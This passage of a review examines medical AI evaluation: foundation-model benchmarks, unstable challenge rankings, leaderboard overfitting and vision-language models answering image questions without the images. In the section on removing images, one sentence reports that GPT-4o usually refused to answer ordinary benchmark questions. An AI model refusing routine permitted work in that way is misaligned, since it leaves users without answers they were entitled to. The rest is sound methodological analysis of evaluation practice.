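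Two other evaluations also found little advantage for foundation models. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable yet?* (2025) reports an average improvement of about 0.5% over ordinary neural networks on brain-computer interface tasks, although the foundation models had millions of parameters and the ordinary networks only thousands. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) compared four foundation models with five conventional ones on three datasets and found that well-tuned conventional models could match or beat the foundation models.

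It is important that baselines are well tuned. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), a widely used small network called EEGNet scored exactly 50% balanced accuracy on one two-class task, whether it learned from 2% of the training data or all of it. A program that gives everybody the same answer would also score 50%. Another conventional network reached 65%, so EEGNet was a weak baseline for that task.

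### ECG benchmarks and their authors' own models

The results for ECG are more favourable to foundation models, but the developers of a new model ran two of the main comparisons. *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) introduced both a benchmark of eight datasets and ten tasks and a model, xECG, which came first on the benchmark with an average rank of 1.50 after fine-tuning and 1.20 with linear probes.

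xECG's lead depended heavily on the task. After fine-tuning, all the foundation models scored between 0.923 and 0.931 on PTB-XL. Another model, ST-MEM, was better than xECG at estimating age. In detecting pauses in breathing in overnight recordings, xECG scored 0.932 and the next-best foundation model scored 0.702. The developers had designed xECG for long recordings, while the competing models could take in only ten seconds at a time. The task is reasonable because long recordings matter in practice, but a benchmark with fewer long recordings would have shown a smaller lead.

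Lewis and colleagues likewise proposed an extended evaluation and the model that scored highest on it. Their model, MS-ECG-FM, is trained to match ECGs with several kinds of hospital report, including heart ultrasound and chest X-ray reports. Its average score across 98 labels was 93.6, compared with 91.5 for ECGFounder, 91.2 for MELP and 83.6 for an encoder with random weights.

This result is more credible because Lewis and colleagues re-ran the competitors on the same cases and tested whether the differences were significant. They also chose the final version of their model without looking at the datasets from other hospitals, although the developers of MERL and MELP had used validation data from those datasets to choose theirs.

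Training on several kinds of report explains only part of MS-ECG-FM's 2.4-point lead over MELP. A version of MS-ECG-FM trained only on automatic ECG reports, as MELP was, scored 92.8. Therefore, 1.6 points of the lead came from other changes, such as a different network design and keeping the signal's original voltage, which doctors use to diagnose an enlarged heart.

xECG has also done well in a test that its developers did not run. Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SignalMC-MED*, used ten-minute recordings from 22,256 emergency department visits, none of which had been part of any model's pretraining. The recordings combined an ECG from a single lead with a light-based pulse measurement. Across 20 tasks, xECG ranked second to a model called CSFM, so its success in BenchECG was not just a product of its developers' choice of tasks.

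Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that models pretrained on heart and pulse signals consistently beat general time-series models, the opposite of what NeuroAtlas found for EEG. In their rankings, this holds for the three best heart models but not for all of them. With the ECG alone, a general model called MOMENT ranked above D-BETA, which had been trained on about 800,000 ECGs. However, D-BETA had been trained on 12-lead recordings, so testing it on a single lead may have put it at a disadvantage.

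Hand-designed ECG measurements ranked fourth overall, ahead of several foundation models. They had the highest average ROC-AUC of any method (0.748) for recognising illnesses that patients already had, such as heart failure and diabetes. CSFM scored 0.735 on the same measure, even when it also used the pulse signal.

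## Whether challenge leaderboards identify the best method

A hidden test set prevents several of the mistakes that inflate scores in papers. Teams can't use the test answers to select features or decide when to stop training. The organisers score every entry in the same way, so nobody has to rely on scores copied from other papers. If a team tunes its model to a public leaderboard, the private scores reveal it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that published studies often have no such check.

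First place depends on the organisers' choices as well as the quality of the method. Organisers choose the test cases, the experts who label them, and the rule that combines the scores into one ranking. The main evidence on how much these choices matter comes from *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, in which Maier-Hein and colleagues analysed 150 challenges, with 549 tasks, held up to the end of 2016. The field has since grown, and *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) counted 241 challenges between 2018 and 2023 alone, so the older figures may not describe current practice.

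### How the scoring rule can decide the winner

Suppose two methods outline the same three tumours and get these Dice scores:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Mean Dice | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Method B wins if the organisers rank the methods by mean Dice score. Method A wins if they rank the methods on each scan and then average the ranks, because it is better on two of the three scans. Method A also wins if they use the median score, by 0.90 to 0.85. All three rules are valid, but the mean gives weight to A's failure on the third scan, which matters if a bad outline could harm a patient. The average rank treats a lead of 0.05 the same as a lead of 0.50.

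Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe a third approach, which tests every pair of methods for a significant difference and ranks each method by how many others it outperforms. This often produces ties, and two methods that tie for first place are both winners.

To see how often such choices matter, Maier-Hein and colleagues asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015 for each team's score on each test case. The organisers of 13 challenges supplied them, and 56 tasks had enough teams and cases for the analysis. In some tasks, almost every team changed position when the researchers combined the scores differently.

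Changing the performance measure had an even larger effect in one task, where the method ranked tenth and last on the Hausdorff distance came first on a popular variant, HD95. The Hausdorff distance was the most common measure after the Dice score. It is the distance between the two outlines at the point on either one that lies furthest from the other, so one stray voxel far from the tumour can greatly increase it. HD95 ignores the largest 5% of the distances.

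Organisers used 97 different measures across the 549 tasks, about half of them in only one task, and gave no reason for their choice in 77% of tasks. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings were more stable when organisers used the mean instead of the median, and averaged before ranking instead of afterwards. But a rule that produces stable rankings can still reward the wrong thing. If doctors care most about avoiding failures, organisers should choose a rule that penalises failures, even if another rule produces more stable rankings.

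### Leaving out the difficult cases

Method A's developers might notice that its outline of the third tumour looks implausible and decide not to submit it. If the organisers ignore missing cases, A's mean rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and it beats B. If they count a missing case as zero, A's mean falls to 0.60 and the team would have done better to submit the bad outline. Ranking each scan separately also removes the incentive to withhold a bad outline, because a team that submits nothing comes last on that scan, where A was already last.

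In 82% of the challenge tasks, the organisers did not say how they handled missing cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated what teams could have gained in the 2015 challenges if the organisers had ignored missing cases. Of the 419 entries that did not win, 25% could have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the 2015 tasks, any team could have won this way.

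The calculation shows what the rules would have allowed, and isn't evidence that anyone cheated. To exploit the loophole, a team would have had to guess which of its outlines were bad without seeing the correct ones, though a missing or absurdly shaped organ is easy to spot. The loophole is easy to close for Dice scores, because zero is the worst possible score. It is harder to close for distances, which have no natural maximum, so organisers have to pick a penalty.

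### Missing information and disagreeing experts

Maier-Hein and colleagues also listed 53 facts that a reader needs to interpret a challenge, such as where the patients came from and how the organisers computed the ranks. For a typical task, the organisers reported 62% of them. For two thirds of the tasks, they did not describe how the experts had made the reference outlines. For 85%, they did not say whether teams could add their own training data, so readers couldn't tell whether the winner had a better method or just more scans. MICCAI made organisers supply most of this information when they proposed challenges for its 2018 conference, so reporting has probably improved.

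The ranking can depend on which expert drew the reference outlines. Four of the 2015 tasks had outlines from more than one expert, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. Scoring the same entries against a different expert's outlines changed the ranking in two of the 13 comparisons for the Dice score, six for the Hausdorff distance and eight for HD95.

The rankings could also change more with the Hausdorff distance than with Dice. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relation. When the Dice rankings differed, tau was at least 0.78. For the Hausdorff distance it fell as low as −0.02, meaning the rankings under the two experts were almost unrelated. Four tasks are too few to say how common this is.

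*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) tested the stability of rankings in classification tasks by repeatedly redrawing the experts' labels for each image at random and ranking the models again. It compared ordinary scores with "soft" versions that account for disagreement between experts. The soft version gave significantly more stable rankings in eight of nine tasks for average precision, but in only three of nine for ROC-AUC. Organisers who have several expert opinions on each image can therefore make some rankings more stable without collecting data from more patients.

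### Small test sets and narrow leads

The typical task in the 150 challenges had only 20 test cases. An average Dice score on 20 cases would have a confidence interval nearly 0.18 wide, based on André and colleagues' figures. Comparing methods on the same cases removes some of that uncertainty, but a few unusual patients can still determine which method ranks first.

Maier-Hein and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how stable challenge rankings are, resampling each task's test cases 1,000 times and ranking the teams again each time. First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks when the ranking used the Dice score, and in 11% and 9% for the two Hausdorff measures. Removing a single test case sometimes changed the winner. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which case was removed.

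Competitions on Kaggle usually have more test cases, but they also attract more teams with nearly equal scores. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight Kaggle competitions on medical images, five on diagnosis and three on segmentation. They measured how much each model's score changed from the public to the private part of the test set, and called the spread of these changes the evaluation noise. If nearly all the scores fall, the teams may have overfitted to the public part, or the two parts may contain different kinds of patients. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also calculated the winner gap, the difference in score between the winning model and the one at the edge of the top 10%.

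In five of the eight competitions, including ones on lung cancer, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull, the noise was larger than the winner gap. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores dropped from the public to the private part by more than the winner gap. Only the other two, on COVID-19 and outlining nerves, had a winner clearly ahead of the rest of the top 10%.

The comparison is rough. The noise includes luck in both parts of the test set, but only the private part decides the winner, so the final rankings may be somewhat more reliable than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, the winner gap is probably too large, because the best of many entries is likely to have been lucky. The winner gap covers the entire top 10%, and the gap between first and second place is smaller, so the order of the leading teams is usually weak evidence of which has the best model.

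Challenge leaderboards can be crowded. In 2026, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a knee MRI competition that ranked 6,299 teams by average ROC-AUC across 12 findings. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) reports one participant's private score of 0.943 and displayed rank of 582. The leaderboard showed scores to three decimals, and 287 teams had the same score.

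### Why the best of many tries scores too high

Trying many models raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose a team trains *k* models with the same true accuracy *μ*. Luck in the choice of test patients moves each measured accuracy up or down with a standard deviation *σ*, and the scores of any two models have a correlation *ρ*. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best one will on average be

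*μ* + *σ* √(1 − *ρ*) *m*ₖ

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two tries, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20.

If 20 versions of the tumour model each have a true accuracy of 88% and are tested on 200 patients, the standard deviation of each score is 2.3 percentage points. The best would score about 92% if the versions made unrelated mistakes. Versions from one team usually fail on many of the same patients, and if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.75, the best would score about 90%. With 20,000 patients, the best would score only about 88.4%, even if the mistakes were unrelated.

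The inflation occurs only if the team uses test scores to choose its model. A team that picks its best model on its own validation patients and then submits it once gets an unbiased test score. Kaggle's public leaderboard lets teams choose by test score, but the private leaderboard then scores the chosen model on fresh cases. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that this protects the final ranking but leaves the public scores unreliable while the competition runs. They proposed a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a new submission beats its previous best by a clear margin, so that teams learn less about the test cases from each attempt.

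The private part can't remove luck among teams, the problem that Oakden-Rayner called "overfitting of the crowds".

### Little overfitting on large test sets

Repeated submissions do less damage than theory might suggest, at least on large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, most of them not medical, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most competitions, the two scores rose together, whereas private scores would have stalled as public scores rose if teams had been fitting their models to the public cases. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also found that the two generally move together, though with considerable variation.

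The most detailed results are for 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most, the average gap between public and private scores was under two points and as likely to be negative as positive, as chance alone would produce. Of the five with larger gaps, four had very small test sets or test data from very few people, and the fifth had split its cases in a way that made the public and private parts differ. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

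Few medical challenges come close to that number. Roelofs and colleagues also found slightly more overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where the gap reached about one point in some competitions. They reasonably call this small, but it is about the size of a typical lead in a medical imaging paper.

The results of Roelofs and colleagues and of Varoquaux and Cheplygina are compatible, because chance can reorder closely matched teams even without any overfitting.

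Improvements on a small public test set may not carry over to other images. In a 2026 muscle ultrasound competition, teams had to measure the thickness of a muscle and the length and angle of its fibre bundles. The public leaderboard used 103 images and the private one 206. After the competition, Kooklan calculated how each design decision in one entry had affected both scores (*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, 2026). Of 20 small corrections made late in the competition, only nine changed the public and private scores in the same direction, where chance would have given about ten.

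A larger change carried over to the private images much better. Some of the images had non-square pixels, which distort angles and lengths. Ignoring this worsened the error score by 0.029 on the public images and 0.037 on the private ones. Most of the late corrections had changed the public score by less than 0.008. This is one participant's account of one entry, but it supports the view that, on a leaderboard with about 100 cases, a large improvement with a known cause is probably real and a small one found by trial and error probably isn't.

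### Private tries on language-model leaderboards

Trying many models distorts a leaderboard's rankings more when developers can hide their failures. The best-documented example is outside medicine, on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

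Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving the model. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on this leaderboard, but the identical copies are a fair test of how much luck matters.

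Outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tried before a lead stopped being good evidence. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. In their examples, 27 related versions inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

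They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on another language-model leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one model. Hidden tries therefore mattered for very few of the claims. The top model's lead was significant on its own, and under the simplest version of the calculation it would remain significant with about 13 to 17 hidden tries but not with 27.

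Neither study shows how often medical teams do this, but it could happen on any medical leaderboard that accepts repeated entries and lets teams withdraw or hide their scores. Allowing only one final submission per team largely prevents it, unless a group enters under several names.

### Entries built from other teams' code

A high rank may also reflect somebody else's work. Kaggle participants often publish their code during a competition, and others can submit it with small changes. Kooklan's 0.943 entry in the knee competition was a public combination of models with a small correction added, and the correction had no visible effect on the leaderboard. Kooklan's own models scored 0.872 and 0.877.

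The muscle ultrasound entry was also a blend. It came 69th of 690 teams with an error score of 0.276 (lower is better), but its final thickness measurements came entirely from three public programs written by other participants. The version that used only Kooklan's own method scored 0.407.

Sharing code is allowed and can produce better models, and Kooklan describes the borrowing openly. But hundreds of neighbouring entries may therefore be near-copies of one method. If they are, a place in the top 10% doesn't show that the team developed a good method, and 300 teams with the same score don't independently confirm that the method works.

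### Rebuilding the entries to a surgical challenge

If a challenge identifies the best method, that method should still perform best when another group builds it from its description. *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible* (Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein, 2023) tested this with ROBUST-MIS, a 2019 challenge on outlining surgical instruments in images from operations. ROBUST-MIS suited the test because its organisers had required every team to submit a detailed description of its method.

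Reinke and colleagues reimplemented the methods of all seven teams. When a description was unclear, they looked in the papers it cited, then in other literature, and finally used the most popular option in similar public code. If two readings seemed equally likely, they trained both versions and kept the one that did better on validation data.

The challenge ranked teams separately on accuracy and robustness. A team's accuracy rank depended on how many rivals it significantly beat. Its robustness score was the Dice value at the fifth percentile of the test images, so a method that completely failed on more than 5% of the images scored zero.

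| Team | Accuracy rank, original | Accuracy rank, rebuilt | Robustness score, original | Robustness score, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| A2 | 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A4 | 4 (tied) | 3 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| A5 | 4 (tied) | 4 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| A6 | 6 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A7 | 7 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Rebuilding the rankings changed the winner for both accuracy and robustness. In the accuracy ranking, the top two teams swapped places and the same two teams remained at the bottom. Kendall's tau between the original and rebuilt accuracy rankings was 0.59. The robustness ranking changed more, with a tau of 0.40, and its original winner, A5, fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

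Reinke and colleagues mainly blame the teams' descriptions of their methods. For one team, they couldn't identify even the basic network design. The biggest gaps concerned how teams altered the training images to add variety and how they chose their final model. The choice of final model could easily decide the robustness ranking, because a team that deliberately chose one that rarely misses instruments would avoid scores of zero.

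Chance in training could also have contributed, since only one team averaged the results of several models. Bosma and colleagues' simulation of a prostate challenge suggests that this effect can be large. But chance should raise some scores and lower others, whereas four of the five robustness scores above zero fell, three of them to almost zero. Missing details would better explain this pattern, although teams might also have submitted the luckiest of several training runs. Separating these causes would require training each rebuilt method several times and measuring how much the ranking changes from run to run.

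One challenge can't show how reproducible challenge results are in general, but most challenges in 2019 probably had worse descriptions than this one. Releasing the code would have removed most of the guesswork. The result matters more to researchers who build on the winning method than to a hospital that wants to use the winning team's trained model.

### Testing how stable a ranking is

Organisers can use the bootstrap to check how stable a ranking is before announcing it. Wiesenfarth and colleagues built it into a free program called challengeR, which takes a table of every team's score on every case. The program plots how often each team finishes in each place across the bootstrap samples. It also shows whether the order changes under other ranking rules and which pairs of teams differ significantly.

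Researchers used bootstrap samples of the test cases to check how stable the rankings were in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 challenge in which 19 teams outlined various organs and tumours. In one task with many test cases, the winner came first in every sample. In another task with only ten test cases, the fifth-placed method could plausibly have come anywhere from fourth to 13th. In some samples of that task, no team was significantly better than any other, so all 19 tied for first. A published table of ranks would not have shown this difference in certainty between the two tasks.

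A ranking that is stable under the bootstrap is still limited evidence that the winner is the best method. With few cases, the bootstrap is unreliable because it only resamples the patients already in the test set. It also keeps the trained models fixed, so it can't show whether a method won through luck in training or whether others can rebuild it. In ROBUST-MIS, the original accuracy ranking was almost perfectly stable under the bootstrap, but the winner changed when Reinke and colleagues rebuilt the methods.

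In the 150 early challenges, only 6% of tasks reported a statistical test. Christodoulou and colleagues found that papers hardly ever report confidence intervals, but several recent challenges have checked their rankings much more thoroughly. Some of these checks confirm a clear winner. In *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), on outlining lymph nodes in the chest, the same team came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples and under every ranking rule the organisers tried. *TriALS* (2026), on liver tumours in CT, had an equally clear winner for scans taken with a contrast agent. On scans taken without contrast, the same team usually came first, but the ranking was less stable.

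Other checks show that first place is uncertain. In *RARE25*, a challenge on finding early cancer in the oesophagus, the winning team came first in 60% of the bootstrap samples and the runner-up in 30%, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026). When teams were ranked by the area under the precision-recall curve, the runner-up came first most often, in 58% of the samples. In *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025), where models judged the quality of heart scans, the ranking was stable under the organisers' chosen measure but much less stable under plain accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026) describes how the organisers of a challenge on ultrasound during labour used challengeR to compare five ranking rules.

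A check can also show that some differences in rank lack statistical support. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports a challenge on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. In the first task, the top two places were well supported, but the confidence intervals for third to ninth place overlapped substantially. In the second task, no team found a reliable way to predict how the disease would develop. No two teams differed significantly, and the best score came almost entirely from predicting that patients would stay stable, which was the most common outcome.

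These examples show that such checks are practical, and that whether a leaderboard identifies the best method varies a lot between challenges. They don't show how common the checks have become, since organisers who publish them may be unusually careful.

Maier-Hein and colleagues asked whether challenges should announce a winner. One alternative is to group teams into tiers when the data can't separate them. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a 2025 challenge whose organisers reported tiers alongside the usual ranks. They tested every pair of entries and counted one as better only if it was significantly better on all the tasks. In one track, the winner was alone in the first tier, and the next five methods, including the organisers' baseline, shared the second. Methods in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, because a larger test set might reveal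 a difference.

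## Whether a high and reproducible score shows medical ability

A test lacks validity if it doesn't measure what readers think it measures. Re-running a method on such a test will only reproduce the same misleading score. Much of the recent evidence on validity comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Developers cite these models' scores on medical questions, and readers may conclude that the models can interpret scans.

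### A reproducible table from the wrong experiment

Sometimes a table is reproducible but describes an experiment nobody ran. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) examined the files of a pilot study in which five families of models wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray studies. Each model was supposed to use two prompts, A and B, for a planned total of 300 reports.

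At first, the study seemed to need only a corrected calculation. The original analysis had dropped missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then matched the remaining results by their position in the list, so it often compared results for different patients or findings. Correct matching raised the number of statistically significant differences from 18 to 20 out of 45 comparisons.

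But the experiment that produced these scores differed from the one reported. According to the code, all 60 requests to Claude labelled A or B used the same third prompt. The models received four X-rays with black and white reversed. The 30 studies came from only 28 patients, and three reports were missing or empty. The scores also measured agreement between two sets of automatically extracted findings, which is narrower than diagnosis. One system extracted the "correct" findings from radiologists' reports, and another extracted findings from the models' reports. Nobody had checked the second system against human readers.

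Kozłowski withdrew the model ranking and the claim that prompt B reduced invented findings. Better statistics could not have made either valid, because the models had not received the intended prompts and images.

### Taking the image away

A benchmark can also be run exactly as described and still not test the ability to read images. Gu and colleagues examined this using six medical benchmarks and six models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their stress tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each combining a short case history with one or more images.

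Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. A case history can be enough for a diagnosis, so these scores don't necessarily mean GPT-5 ignores images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text.

Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, then changed the answer options. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

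| Answer options | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong answers taken from other questions | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Shuffling the answer options tests whether a model relies on their order. After shuffling, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image but eight more with it, so both changes could be mostly chance.

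Replacing a question's wrong answers tests whether they help a model find the right one. The original wrong answers apparently did help, since GPT-5 without the image did no better than guessing once they were replaced. It may have remembered the original questions, or the original set of options may have hinted at what the image showed. With the image, the replacements made the task easier because they seldom fitted what it showed.

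GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the original questions without the image because it usually refused to answer. A doctor might prefer a refusal, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they concede that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images, because it would have scored at most 16.7% by repeating its old answers.

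### Why a model can be right without the image

A model can sometimes answer a question about a medical image from medical knowledge alone. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski et al., 2026) gives an example from Poland's specialist exams. The question shows a head CT taken after an injury and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, while the fifth gives the usual cause of bleeding beneath that membrane. Anyone who knows the two conditions can pick out the false statement without seeing the scan, so a correct answer is evidence of medical knowledge but not of the ability to read a CT.

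Models can also answer some questions using clues that require no medical knowledge. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 7,706 questions from six datasets. A group of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. One clue was that the correct option was often the longest or most specific. When the researchers edited 306 such questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, although the edits may also have made some wrong answers more plausible. They stress that the same feature can be a clue in one question and legitimate evidence in another. For example, a chest tube might give away the diagnosis in one question but be the subject of another.

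A model can also learn the patterns in a benchmark without having seen the test questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The underlying model was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays, though the other models may not have used the same patterns.

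Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when they received no images. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On one five-option benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, which is 31% of GPT-5.1's score with images.

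### Contamination and validity in 56 benchmarks

A model may also have seen the test questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. This is hard to prove for commercial models because outsiders can't inspect their training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) asks models to reconstruct a missing question from its answer options, but treats success only as a rough sign of memorisation, because a model can sometimes infer the question from the options. Pokrywka and colleagues asked models to pick out an exam question's original wording from among several paraphrases. They concluded that contamination was negligible, but did not run this check on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the best exam results.

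Few benchmark developers deal with contamination. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks for language models against 46 criteria, ranging from the choice of task to long-term maintenance. A language model proposed a score from 0 to 2 for each criterion, and three researchers checked the scores.

| Finding | Benchmarks (of 56) |
|---|---|
| Did not address contamination | 49 |
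| Did not test robustness, for example to altered inputs | 50 |
| Did not test whether models can express uncertainty | 51 |
| Gave a convincing analysis of whether the questions cover the claimed knowledge and skills | 30 |
| Used highly realistic clinical scenarios | 21 |

The 49 benchmarks aren't necessarily contaminated. Chen and colleagues used only public documents, so they could have missed precautions that developers never described. But some precautions are simple, such as adding a unique marker to the files so that AI companies can filter the questions out of their training data.

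### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models do benefit from images. On the Polish image questions for which Pokrywka and colleagues had candidates' answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% and the candidates scored 70.1%. The researchers also identified 140 questions that depend mainly on the image. On these, the model scored 73.6% with the image and 54.3% without it. On the other 146, the image made little difference (84.3% with it and 80.8% without).

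Removing or swapping a whole image can't show whether a model uses the right part of it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that four of eight openly available models kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one from another patient with the opposite diagnosis. The two X-rays differ in many ways besides the disease, so the answers that did change may have changed for other reasons.

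Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, designed a more precise test. They used software to replace only the lesion, such as a polyp, with plausible background, and asked whether the finding was present. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Their main measure was

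evidence sensitivity gap = (share of erased images on which the model does not report the finding) − (the same share for control images)

Replies that ask for a better image don't count towards either share. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer or only reacts to signs of editing. A perfect model scores 1.

They tested nine commercial models, four of which appear below with a small model they trained themselves, MedScope-4B.

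| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on normal images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.27 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.76 |

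The first column of scores alone would make the models seem almost equally good. When the image was plain grey, all nine models returned a request for a better image instead of a finding, so their answers were not based on the question alone.

However, some erasures were imperfect. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. The nine commercial models still reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%) on the 20 images that the two doctors accepted as free of it. These interim results suggest that leftover traces of the lesion explain only part of the problem. The models may also respond to the surrounding tissue or to an instrument in the picture.

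MedScope-4B scored much better, but Gurram and colleagues had trained it on images with erased lesions. When they tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view, it did no better than the model they had started from. Training for a stress test can therefore raise the score on that test without improving performance on ordinary images.

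### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful for a first selection of models. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers cheaply and without involving patients. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, value leaderboards because they compare models on the same tasks, and recommend combining them with information about each model's intended use and limits to draw up a shortlist. On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 81% and DeepSeek-VL2 scored 33%, so a hospital would have little reason to investigate DeepSeek-VL2 further. A low score is often easier to interpret than a high one, although GPT-4o's refusals are an exception.

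Developers can also replace a benchmark with a harder one once most models do well on it. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven language models written cases in a clean form and again with complications such as irrelevant details or contradictory statements. On one clean set, five of the seven got 39 of 40 cases right. In another set, the patient's account contradicted the medical evidence, for example by denying heavy drinking despite blood tests that pointed to it. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of the judgments it had got right on the clean versions, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 cases, but the harder version revealed a difference that the clean one would not have shown. Harder image tests can separate models too: in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as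 a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), only the newest leading models did well in most scenarios, and the best accuracy in one format was 75%.

Another approach is to remove questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and dropped every question that at least one model got right without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions remained, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. But many of the removed questions may have been sound, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about half of the questions.

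Filtering can also leave a higher share of faulty questions. Wang and colleagues built a 1,000-question set on which models scored 5.2% without the image and 26.6% with the full input. Of the 70 errors they examined during development, 29 came from problems with the question or data, the largest group. A low score on such a set may therefore partly reflect faulty questions.

A new public benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this, and 14 of the 35 benchmarks in MedHELM, a medical leaderboard run by Stanford University, are private. But outsiders can't check private questions, just as they can't check a challenge's hidden test set.

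## Proposals for independent evaluation and the objections to them

The developers of a method usually also train the methods it is compared with, choose the test cases, calculate the scores and decide what to publish. Reformers want other people to take over some of these tasks. Their proposals range from checklists, which leave every task with the developers, to tests inside hospitals on data that the developers never see.

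### Checklists for challenge papers

Organisers of early challenges often left out information such as the scoring rules, a problem that a reporting checklist addresses. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019) provides one for papers about challenges, inspired by CONSORT, the checklist that journals such as the *Lancet* and *JAMA* require with reports of randomised trials. Organisers enter the page where each item appears, so a reviewer can see what is missing and ask for it.

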